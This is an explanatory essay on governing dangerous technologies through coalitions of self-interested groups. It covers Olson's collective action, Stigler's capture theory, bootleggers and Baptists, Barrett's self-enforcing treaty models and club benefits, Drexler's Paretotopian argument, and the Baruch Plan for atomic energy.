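# Special-interest coalitions as a way to govern powerful technology

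## What it means to govern a technology through self-interest

A regime is a set of rules, and the bodies that run them, that several parties accept for one area of activity. Some regimes cover technologies that can do great damage, such as nuclear reactors or nerve gas, and the groups subject to them rarely want the same things. Governing through self-interest is one way to handle these differences. It rests on the idea that rules for a powerful technology last when every group able to block or break them prefers them to what would happen otherwise, even if the groups have different motives.

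In a hypothetical case, a company sells a desk-sized neutron source that finds cracks in aircraft parts but can be misused to make radioactive material. A legislature is considering a licence that would require every owner to register the machine, fit a sealed recorder and admit an inspector once a year. The largest maker backs the bill because its machines already carry a recorder and its cheapest competitors' machines do not. The defence ministry backs it because officials want to know where the machines are and who is buying them abroad. A university laboratory that had feared a ban could continue its experiments under the licence, and two of its physicists will help write the technical standards. A campaign group started by parents after a radiation accident wants to reduce accidents and to get credit for doing so.

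These four form an interest coalition, meaning groups with different aims that back the same rule because each gains from it. Each is also a special interest, a group whose own stake in a rule is large enough to make it organise and lobby. This definition covers the parents as well as the manufacturer, though the phrase is usually an insult. The coalition depends on each member continuing to gain from the rule. If a competitor learned to build the recorder for a few dollars, the largest maker would lose its advantage and might start lobbying for a lighter rule, even though the machine would be just as dangerous. In economists' terms, a party must gain by joining and must also gain by complying once it has joined.

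The same four kinds of group turn up in most disputes over dangerous technologies, with roughly these stakes:

| Group | What it usually wants | What it can contribute | What it can withhold, or do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Markets, and rules they can plan around | Money, technical data, products that comply | Keep data back, lobby against the rule, move production abroad |
| Governments | Security, and an advantage over other states | Laws, inspectors, funds | Refuse to sign or enforce, run a secret programme |
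| Scientists | Freedom to do research, and standing | Knowledge of what is dangerous and how to detect it | Refuse advice, ignore the rule in the laboratory |
| Campaign groups | Prevention of the harm, and influence | Public attention, moral backing, a watch on offenders | Denounce the rule as a sell-out |

Scientists also have interests, though they seldom call them that. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that if airlines try to capture the board that regulates them, we should expect professors to try to capture the National Science Foundation (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). Officials have private stakes as well. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's edited collection *The Politics of Regulation*, gives the example of drug regulators. They fear approving the next thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects,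 much more than they worry about patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved.

### Duty, force and interest

Persuasion is the most obvious alternative. If everyone who matters comes to believe in a shared duty to avoid some harm, perhaps nobody has to be offered anything for their support. Persuasion takes few resources, and it can start before anyone knows who would win or lose from a rule. But each party still has a reason to leave the sacrifices to the others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common goal unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate incentive, even when they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. By that argument, if a thousand laboratories all considered an experiment too risky, many would still run it, because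 one laboratory's restraint would make no visible difference.

A dominant state can also impose the rule by force. It needs nobody's consent, which is a large advantage when some party will never agree. But the state has to maintain that force, the parties under threat have a strong reason to hide what they are doing, and the rule probably lasts only about as long as the state's dominance. For many technologies, no state is dominant, or power is split between two rivals.

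Force and self-interest can overlap. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, traces law and order to conquerors who wanted tax revenue and could collect little from people living in chaos. Actual regimes combine persuasion, force and self-interest. In the invented case, the parents persuade, the inspector can call the police, and the largest maker profits. Regimes differ in how much they rely on self-interest, and a rough test is whether the rules would survive if the persuasion stopped or the strongest state stopped enforcing them.

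### Why small groups out-organise the public

The public usually has more at stake in total in a dangerous technology than any firm does, but it is the group least likely to organise. Olson's explanation starts from the fact that a group cannot exclude any member from a benefit won for all of them. A farmer gets a tariff's higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and his dues alone would almost never decide the vote. So he has reason to become a free rider, a party that enjoys the benefit of a rule without bearing its cost.

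If a rule is worth V in total to a group of n identical members, and the campaign for it costs c, one member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if V/n is greater than c. Suppose V is $10 million and c is $100,000. In a group of two firms, each stands to gain $5 million, so either would pay. With ten firms, the share is $1 million, still well above the cost. With a million households, the share is $10, so none would pay. Two firms can also bargain, because each notices what the other does, but bargaining doesn't help the households, because one household's refusal doesn't change what any other stands to gain.

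Small groups are prone to what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The member with the largest stake provides as much of the common benefit as it wants for itself. The smaller members receive the same amount, so they see little reason to add anything. Olson found this pattern in military alliances and international organisations. Anyone building a regime should therefore expect one large state or firm to contribute more than its share and to be aware that it does.

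Olson's evidence from American business fits the theory for both small and large groups. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members, and single industries of that size kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. Business as a whole is a large group and has the usual problems of one. About 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its money, and the association failed to stop the measures it most disliked. The theory therefore suggests that business is strongest when a rule covers only one industry with a handful of producers, though it gives no reason to think that business always wins. New technologies often start out as industries of this kind.

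Large groups can organise if they give members something that outsiders do not get. Olson's best case is the American Farm Bureau Federation. From 1914 the federal government helped pay for county agents who taught farmers improved methods, and many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed a local bureau. Members got priority for the agent's time. The federation had 466,000 members by 1921. An agreement then limited what the agents could do for the bureaus, and by 1933 membership had dropped to 163,000, even though the federation was helping pass laws that farmers liked. Olson presumes, but cannot prove, that farmers had been joining to get the agent's help.

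Olson warned in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic bodies. Many campaign groups look more like those bodies than like a cartel, so the theory explains campaign groups less well than it explains the other three members of the coalition.

### What industries ask for

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that organised industries more often seek regulation than resist it. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from its design and operation. The state can lawfully coerce, which no firm can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products (dairy farmers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

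An industry that can get barriers to entry will usually prefer them to cash. By Stigler's figure, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though a payment of $2.5 billion would have pleased the refiners just as well. The refiners took the quotas because every newcomer to refining could have claimed a share of the cash. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since it began regulating American airlines in 1938.

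Voters put up with it because each of them loses a little, and finding out how much would take more effort than the loss is worth. But a politician who turns down ten industries gains ten organised opponents and no comparable group of supporters.

Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that every American state had imposed by the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits where trucks competed with them, which was on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long and where the roads were good. These three factors account for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. That is decent evidence that interests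 shaped the rules, though farmers and railways wanted opposite things, and the third factor, damage to the roads, was a real public concern. A second test, on the dates at which states began to license eleven occupations, gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded were not robust.

### Who pays and who gains

Wilson thought capture by industry explained some regulation but was far too simple an explanation for the rest. According to DeLong, Wilson's alternative sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few parties or on many.

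| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse a scattered public against an organised opponent |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the winners organise and the losers hardly notice | Majoritarian politics: no small group has much reason to fight |

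Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* points out that what matters is where people believe the costs and benefits fall. Those beliefs can change faster than the actual costs and benefits. The same introduction describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994, so the scattered public does sometimes win.

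A rule whose only effect is to prevent a disaster belongs in the entrepreneurial box. Everyone gains a little safety while a few developers bear the expense, so by Olson's argument the rule is unlikely to succeed. Governing through self-interest means moving the rule out of that box by attaching a benefit that an organised group will fight for, such as the protected market in the invented case. The risk is that this benefit grows and the public ends up paying for it, which would turn the rule into client politics presented as a safety measure.

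DeLong relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits, as is usually the case with a new technology. A firm that cannot tell whether it would gain or lose from a rule may accept it more easily than it would later, but it also has no strong reason to defend it. Wilson did not think that interests explained everything. He compared a single explanation of regulatory politics to a single explanation of disease, and he also gave weight to ideas, including what an agency's executives had learned in college a decade or two earlier.

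### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle expected to teach regulators some economics when he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed rules, in 1976. He found that many regulators already knew the economics, and was more surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983, explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are also content because the law is easy to administer.

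Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and a business that gains from the rule can help pay for their campaigns. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when a widely shared public concern had a "solution" that also moved money to an organised group. Some observers see DuPont's support for a treaty on CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, as an example.

The Sunday law can stand for decades and satisfy both of its backers while preventing little drinking, because the bootlegger's profit depends on people continuing to drink on Sundays. In the invented case, the maker of neutron sources is a better partner than a bootlegger because it sells the recorder that the rule requires and loses nothing if accidents stop. For the public, whether a firm profits from compliance or evasion matters more than whether the coalition holds.

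Coalitions of this kind are hard to break up because their members remember how hard they fought to win the rule. Yandle listed several things that can do it, starting with technological change. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, benefited from regulation until microwave, computer and satellite systems opened markets that the same rules kept it out of, and those markets came to look more attractive than its protected business. The example is worrying for rules about a fast-moving technology, since changes in the technology could break up the coalition that supports them. The theory has also been used more than it has been tested. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published in 1999, Yandle called the account "perhaps novel but crude".

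### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Stigler's article is the standard reference for the idea, although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

The standing objection to governing through self-interest is that it invites capture, because the method is to find out what powerful groups would accept and give them some of it. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm merely tolerates a rule or wrote it for itself. A rule's durability does not settle the question, because captured rules can also last. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new trunk airlines out for more than thirty years, which hurt passengers and people who wanted to start airlines. By Olson's reasoning, such groups do not organise, so a coalition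 of everyone able to wreck a rule would leave them out.

Later economists have softened the charge but not withdrawn it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that private interests distort regulation but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, holds that a rule can improve safety and still damage competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Large drug companies can afford the American requirement to prove that new medicines are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the business after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Fixed compliance costs favour large firms, but when politicians share out a quota, they can favour small firms because there are more of them. The oil quotas, for example,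 gave the smallest refiners 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent.

Environmental regulation shows how the same firms can both support a regime and distort it. Established firms fought the American rules hard in the 1960s. Once the rules were in place and slowed the entry of new competitors, some of those firms opposed reforming them, according to the Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen*. A regime can thus create its own defenders after it takes effect, which is encouraging for anyone who has to start without a coalition. But those firms were defending rules that favoured them against reforms that would have made the rules more balanced and effective.

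Stigler had no patience with critics who responded to capture by lecturing the regulators. He wrote that getting a different commission requires changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry. This advice also relies on self-interest. For a dangerous technology, it means finding groups that lose something when the rule stops preventing harm, and giving them enough information and standing to object. The parents in the invented case would qualify if they were still organised ten years after the accident.

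## When a coalition of interests should hold or split, in theory

Wilson's boxes indicate who is likely to fight over a rule, but a rule can be adopted despite opposition and still collapse a few years later. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) studied what makes rules last, using environmental cases such as air quality, groundwater depletion and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that thin the ozone layer. They argued that regulations work best when the regulated benefit tangibly from them.

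Oye and Maxwell named two situations after the economists whose theories fit them. In a "Stiglerian" situation, the regulated firms profit from the rule and everyone else pays a little. The firms lobby for the rule and nobody has much reason to attack it, so it tends to be stable. In an "Olsonian" situation, many people gain a little and a few firms bear the cost. The firms organise better than the beneficiaries, so the rule tends to be unstable. Oye and Maxwell propose compensating the losers in Olsonian situations, which can give them roughly the same incentives as firms in a Stiglerian situation.

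Seabright (1993), in *Managing Local Commons*, applies similar reasoning to preserving species. He thinks policy often works better when it raises the income of whoever controls access than when it relies on trade conventions. A village that earns money from living elephants has a reason to keep poachers out, and it will probably notice them sooner than a customs officer would.

The theory can easily become circular, because one can nearly always find some way in which the regulated gained from a rule that lasted. The theory predicts something only if there is evidence of those gains apart from the rule's survival, preferably from before anyone knew whether the rule would last.

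### Getting everyone with a veto to join

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for a machine that two companies make. Compared with having no rule, the five groups with a say would gain or lose these invented amounts:

| Party | Gain or loss ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Leading producer | +30 |
| Lagging producer | −20 |
| Government | +25 |
| Scientists | +5 |
| Campaign group | +10 |
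| **Total** | **+50** |

The participation condition requires that a party be better off inside the regime than outside it. All of the five parties except the lagging producer meet it. If the lagging producer has no way to stop the rule, the other four can outvote it. But it may have a veto in practice, perhaps because it can move its factory abroad or because its home government has to sign. In that case the rule fails, even though the parties together would gain 50.

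A side payment can keep the coalition together by giving money, technology or another concession to a party that would otherwise lose from the rule. The lagging producer needs more than 20 to come out ahead, and the other four gain 70 between them, so they can easily cover it. If the leading producer and the government pay 12 each, the lagging producer ends up 4 ahead, the leading producer keeps 18 and the government keeps 13. The total gain is still 50 because the payment only moves money between members.

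In practice, the lagging producer may hold out for much more than 20, because it can see how much the others stand to gain. The government and the leading producer could each afford the whole payment alone, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. The lagging producer may also exaggerate its losses. Libecap, an economist who has studied agreements on ocean fish, endangered species and the ozone layer, lists four obstacles to such deals: this kind of hidden information, scientific uncertainty about costs and benefits, differences in what people want, and the difficulty of securing compliance and handling new entrants.

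A threat can replace some or all of the payment. The table measures losses relative to having no rule, but the lagging producer may not expect to remain unregulated. If the legislature would otherwise ban the machine, the company would lose 35. The rule costs it only 20, so it would be 15 better off and should accept without being paid. If the company thinks a ban is possible but not certain, it should accept when it puts the chance above 20/35, or about 57 per cent. Threatening a ban costs less than paying the company, but it works only if the company believes the legislature would pass the ban.

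The leading producer gains 30 even though complying costs it money too. Suppose the rule adds $1 to the cost of each machine it makes and $5 to the cost of each machine the lagging producer makes, and the market price rises by $3. The leading producer then earns $2 more on each of the 15 million machines it sells a year, a gain of 30. The lagging producer earns $2 less on each of its 10 million, a loss of 20. Backing a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself is called raising rivals' costs.

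As with the neutron-source maker's recorder, the advantage would vanish if the lagging producer also found a way to comply for $1. If competition then held the price rise to $1, neither company would gain or lose from the rule. The rule would lose its richest supporter and its only opponent, so it might survive with little enthusiasm from anyone. A change of government could be a greater threat. If new ministers put no value on the rule, the remaining supporters would still gain 45 between them, but the scientists and campaigners could afford at most 15 of the compensation, and the leading producer would have to pay the rest.

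### Why restraint among ten states stops at three

States have no court above them to enforce their agreements the way a domestic court can enforce a deal between two companies. Barrett (1999) sees this as the central difficulty with treaties in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and do what it promised. The compliance condition is the requirement that a member be better off keeping the rules than breaking them.

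A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how demanding this is. In it, ten identical states can each give up a dangerous activity. A state that does so loses 8, and every state, including that one, gains 3. A state acting alone therefore has a net loss of 5.

| States that restrain themselves | Net result for each of them | Result for each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
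| 1 | −5 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 66 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 88 |
| 10 | 22 | – | 220 |

Everyone would be much better off if all ten held back. To see why they don't, suppose that the members of a treaty decide together whether holding back is worth it for them as a group. In a treaty of three, each member nets 1 by holding back, so they do. If one quit, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop too and the quitter would get nothing. Each member therefore stays to keep its gain of 1. In a treaty of four, each member nets 4, but a member that quits gets 9, because the other three still gain from holding back and will continue. So one of the four leaves. No outsider wants to join the three either, since it would give up 9 to get 4.

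In the full model, which appears in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and related papers, states choose how much to do. A paper published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten countries and a shared pollutant. Three of them sign, which raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000. Without an agreement, each country cuts 40 units. Two signatories would cut 80 each and three would cut 120 each, so the other signatories do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, compares this to a carrot and stick. In the ten-country example, both are too small to keep a fourth country in the agreement.

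The stable treaty in the simple example has three members, but according to the FAO paper, other assumptions about costs and benefits give treaties with anywhere from no signatories to every country. When many countries share a problem, though, large treaties form only where cooperation adds very little, so a long list of signatories may mean only that there was little to gain. The same pattern appears in the simple example if each act of restraint gives every state 0.9 instead of 3. It then takes nine members to make restraint worthwhile, and a treaty of nine is stable. That treaty achieves 9 of a possible 10 units of benefit, whereas the treaty of three achieves 66 of a possible 220.

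According to Barrett, repeated dealings can sustain full cooperation between two patient parties, but may not do so among three or more. States that meet year after year can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but Barrett argues that they can also renegotiate. If one of ten members drops out, the other nine still net 19 each from restraint. They would lose all of that by carrying out the threat, so they would rather forgive the defector or carry on without it. Barrett also concludes that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riding then takes the harshest punishments.

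Side payments help with participation but don't fix the problem. If a fourth state joined the treaty of three, the original members would gain 3 each, or 9 in total. They could pay the newcomer the 5 it gives up by joining and still have about 2.3 each instead of 1. But any one of them could then get 9 by quitting while the other three states kept restraining themselves. Barrett argues that payments can settle how to share the burden of a deal but, on their own, have virtually no effect on how much cooperation the parties can sustain.

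Joining a treaty and complying with it are also closely connected. A state can usually withdraw by giving notice, so there is little point in punishing a member for breaking the rules if it can leave without penalty. At worst, a member that cheats behaves as if it had never joined, so Barrett reasons that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can also deter them from cheating without further effort. He assumes that others can see the cheating, which is often untrue of weapons and laboratory work.

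High compliance with treaties is weak evidence that they change what states do, because states may sign only what they would have done anyway. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that nearly every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and that compliance was perfect, because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was 30 per cent above its target in 2005. Barrett's standard is that a treaty must meet three requirements at once, though one or two are easy to meet: it must attract members, get them to comply and require substantial changes.

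### Club benefits

A club benefit is an advantage open only to members of a regime, such as the right to trade with other members. It addresses the weakness in the ten-state example, where outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves.

Suppose all ten states have joined and one considers leaving. It would avoid the burden of restraint, which is 8, but lose the 3 it gets from its own restraint, for a net gain of 5. If membership also carries a benefit worth at least 5, the state gains nothing by leaving. With a benefit of 6, each state nets 28 inside the full treaty and would get 27 outside it. A fixed benefit of 6 would be enough to attract each state whatever the others did.

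Most real club benefits grow with the club, because access to a market of nine countries is worth more than access to a market of two. If the benefit is worth 1 for each other member, a state breaks even on joining when five others are in and gains when there are six or more. In the full treaty, each state's benefit is 9 and none wants to leave, but no state wants to be the first to join. The same ten states could end up in a complete treaty or in none, depending on what each expects the others to do.

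This explains why many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. If the threshold in this example is seven, a state can sign without risk, because it owes nothing until there are seven signatories, and after that it has at least six other members and prefers to belong. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives the general argument and adds that the agreements on the ozone layer and on oil pollution at sea had similar designs.

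Barrett and Dannenberg also study a difficulty with the best-known proposal of this kind, the economist William Nordhaus's "climate club". Its members would put a tariff on imports from non-members, and Nordhaus assumed that the outsiders would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find that promise credible, because a state that faces a tariff has a strong incentive to impose one in return. If outsiders retaliate and keep trading freely with one another, staying outside becomes more attractive. In the ten-state example, a state would then break even on joining only if seven others were members, rather than five.

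Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory on students at two German universities. In the main treatments, 400 students played for money in groups of five, each handing in a red card to contribute to a common good or a black card to free ride. After a first phase, groups could vote to switch to a game in which trade benefits depended on contributing. One voting rule required only a single vote to switch. The other required as many votes as the theory required for success, and if the group switched, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute.

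When the trade benefits were large, 19 of 20 groups tried the linked game under each rule. Of the 19 that could switch on a single vote, 15 cooperated very successfully and four failed, while almost all of those that needed the minimum number did well. The difference was greater when the trade benefits were small. All 20 groups switched when one vote was enough, but fewer than half cooperated. With the minimum number, three-quarters switched, and those groups succeeded. So the clause made groups slower to begin but less likely to fail. Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments with armies and voters, but the experiment shows that people can miss an outcome better for all of them even when the rules of the game are clear.

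Withholding a club benefit usually also hurts the members who withhold it, so the threat to do so is not always believable. Barrett gives the American steel tariffs of 2002 as a case where such a threat worked. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs and allowed the European Union to retaliate with its own. The EU chose targets such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state closely contested in the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Neither side considered leaving the organisation during the dispute, because membership was worth too much to them.

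Trade penalties are more credible where production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, because members then have their own reasons to block imports from those countries. They work less well when the harm comes from almost everything a country makes, as with greenhouse gases, because customs officers cannot work out the emissions behind each product. Barrett adds that it is acceptable to penalise free riders, but acceptable to penalise countries with no interest in solving the problem only if someone compensates them. The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban with payments to poorer countries.

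Club benefits also depend on verification, which is how parties check that others keep the rules. A member that cheats in secret still gains 5. If it would lose a club benefit of 9 when caught, cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of detection is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. With a club benefit of only 5, detection would have to be certain to cancel the gain. A regime with weak inspection therefore needs a larger club benefit to deter cheating.

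### Could a vast gain align rivals by itself?

The mechanisms so far redistribute a limited gain. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the gain could become so large that rivals would stop fighting over it. In a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects advanced AI to enormously expand what the world can produce. He calls futures in which nearly everyone is far better off "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps someone and harms nobody.

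The argument depends on diminishing returns. Drexler assumes for illustration that the value of wealth is logarithmic, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources and the total grows 1,000-fold. If they keep an even split, each ends up with 1,000 times what it had, which is about 10 doublings. A rival that took 90 per cent would end up with 1,800 times what it had, which adds only 0.85 of a doubling.

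In Drexler's phrase, "greed brings risk". If a failed grab forfeits the whole gain, the rival is risking the 10 doublings it would get from an even split to win another 0.85, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10/10.85, or about 92 per cent. If total resources grew by just 50 per cent, an even split would be worth 0.58 of a doubling and a successful grab 1.43, so a chance above about 41 per cent would be enough. The larger growth therefore seems to make a grab foolish when it might otherwise be tempting.

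But the result relies on the assumption about failure. If the loser instead keeps 10 per cent and the growth happens anyway, a grab is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 73 per cent, whether resources grow 1,000-fold or not at all. With logarithmic value, growth adds the same number of doublings to every share, so it cancels out. Rivals hold back because fighting might destroy the gain, not simply because the gain is large. A state that expected to win a technological race quietly, with little risk to the growth, would still have a reason to try.

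Drexler restated the case in 2024 in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which makes a point that partly rescues it. He doubts that value stays logarithmic over such large increases. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. If later doublings count for less than the first ones, the extra share from a grab does lose value as the total grows, even when growth itself is not in danger.

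Drexler acknowledges that wealth can't buy some things. People who care about status want more than others have, though he thinks great abundance would soften this somewhat. He calls the desire for power over others "problematic" and connects it to the security of weaker parties. He claims that effective defences could protect a party with few resources from one with many, but he leaves most of the argument for later work. This is a large gap, because a state that fears attack can't count on enjoying its half of anything, so it may not believe in the 10 doublings it is supposed to protect.

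Rivals also have to believe in the gains before they arrive. In 2018, Drexler said that serious policy discussion did not yet allow for the possibilities he had in mind, and he wanted people to draft agreements for when events forced governments to reconsider. His argument is therefore best treated as a reason rivals might accept a deal, though they would still need inspection and some protection against being cheated.

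### A rule that pays its backers

The capture objection applies to every mechanism described above. The table for the two-company example leaves out the people who buy the machine. They buy 25 million machines a year and pay $3 more for each, or $75 million in total. Including them turns the overall gain of $50 million into a loss of $25 million. The rule is then worth having only if it also saves the public more than $25 million a year in harm not already included in the other figures.

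No buyer will organise over $3, and the table also leaves out companies that might have entered the market. All five groups could therefore be content with a rule that left the country as a whole worse off.

The best reply is to ask what would happen otherwise. Yandle discusses a fishing association that, without legal authority, regulated the price of fish and how they were caught in the name of conservation. He asks whether it is better to ravage a shared fishery than to let an association limit access and preserve it. In *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, an earlier version of their argument, Oye and Maxwell (1993) accept that capture harms consumers and would-be competitors but hold that it may still serve the general interest in managing a shared resource. They call their optimism moderate and the observation behind it "perverse".

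That reply is convincing when the harm is severe and no fairer rule could get past the groups with a veto, but it does not justify paying those groups more than they need. The leading producer in the example gains 30 but would support the rule for 5, so the other 25 is unnecessary. A fee on its sales could return that money to the buyers without losing the producer's support. The participation condition gives a rough measure of capture: the amount a party receives beyond what it needs to join. Outsiders will seldom know the exact figure, and companies have good reason to hide it, but open payments are easier to examine than a barrier to entry.

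The reply is weaker for people the bargain leaves out altogether. They may prefer the captured rule to disaster and still have a fair complaint that nobody asked them about the alternatives. A coalition has no reason to include them unless they gain a way to block the rule or one of its members loses support by ignoring them.

According to these theories, a coalition is most likely to hold under the following conditions:

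- **Gains for pivotal groups.** Every party that could block or wreck the rules is better off with them than without them.
- **Compensation for losers.** Those who would lose, and who have a veto, receive enough to change their minds, and someone has a reason to keep paying.
- **Club benefits.** Members get something valuable that outsiders do not, and can believably withhold it.
- **Verification.** Cheating is likely enough to come to light that the penalty outweighs the gain.
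- **A credible worse alternative.** The parties expect something they like less, such as a ban, an accident or an arms race, if the deal fails.
- **Gains that survive change.** A new technology or a new government would not remove the reasons that the main backers had for joining.

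## Atomic energy: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At the end of 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Within six months it had offered to give them up under international control, but the offer failed. The much looser arrangement that followed in the 1950s and 1960s is still in force. It let five states keep their bombs and helped the others build reactors.

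Both schemes had to deal with the fact that civilian nuclear technology can also help make bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. An ordinary reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once it is separated from the spent fuel. A complete ban would have meant giving up the cheap electricity and new medicines that many people expected in 1945, so governments argued instead about who should hold the dangerous parts of the technology.

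### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to study international control of atomic energy. Its leaders were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It was the most detailed American proposal of those years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

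Oppenheimer's group did not think inspection alone would be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations under licence from the Authority, using fuel it supplied. An inspector who found a government running its own enrichment plant would not need to work out what the plant was for, because owning it would break the rules.

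The group also planned for failure. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left holding all of them if the United Nations broke down. The United States would transfer its facilities in stages and its bombs last. It had no set date to stop making bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes enforcement as relying on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

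Part of the plan depended on "denaturing", an unproven technique. Oppenheimer hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it useless for explosives but still good for power. The report admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process. Other scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and it never worked as he had hoped.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He opened his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 by offering a choice "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His version differed from Oppenheimer's in several ways:

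- **Punishment.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
- **Mines.** Private companies would keep mining and refining. The Authority would own only activities that were dangerous to world security, and would license or inspect the rest.
- **Order of steps.** A survey of Soviet uranium and other resources would come first, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

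### Who would have gained in 1946

Scientists were the plan's most committed supporters. The Authority would have given them laboratories and colleagues abroad, and some relief from the secrecy that General Leslie Groves had imposed as head of the wartime bomb project. But professional interest does not explain the risks they took. The physicist Leo Szilard published an open letter to Stalin calling for international control, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting him for it. Once the bomb existed, the scientists had little to withhold. Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him at a distance afterward.

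Baruch's version would have let mining companies keep the uranium business they would have lost under Oppenheimer's. Baruch took advice from friends in finance and industry, including Fred Searls, a mining engineer with the Newmont company. These facts are only weak evidence of industry capture. Zaidi and Dafoe list protection of private industry as one possible motive for the changes, along with Baruch's vanity and a wish to limit the American risk if the deal failed. The concession also did nothing for the Soviet Union, which, unlike the mining companies, could wreck the regime abroad.

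The American military had more to lose from a deal, because the army was sending soldiers home and commanders saw the bomb as a substitute for the divisions they would need to defend Europe. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union was twenty years from a bomb. He was also secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and by December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of world uranium output. If both claims were right, the United States could refuse a deal and stay ahead for decades. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his team preferred this outcome to any further compromise.

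The figures were badly wrong. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American wartime science, expected the Soviet Union to catch up much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American planners were also poorly informed about their own arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. American leaders therefore overestimated how well off they would be without a deal.

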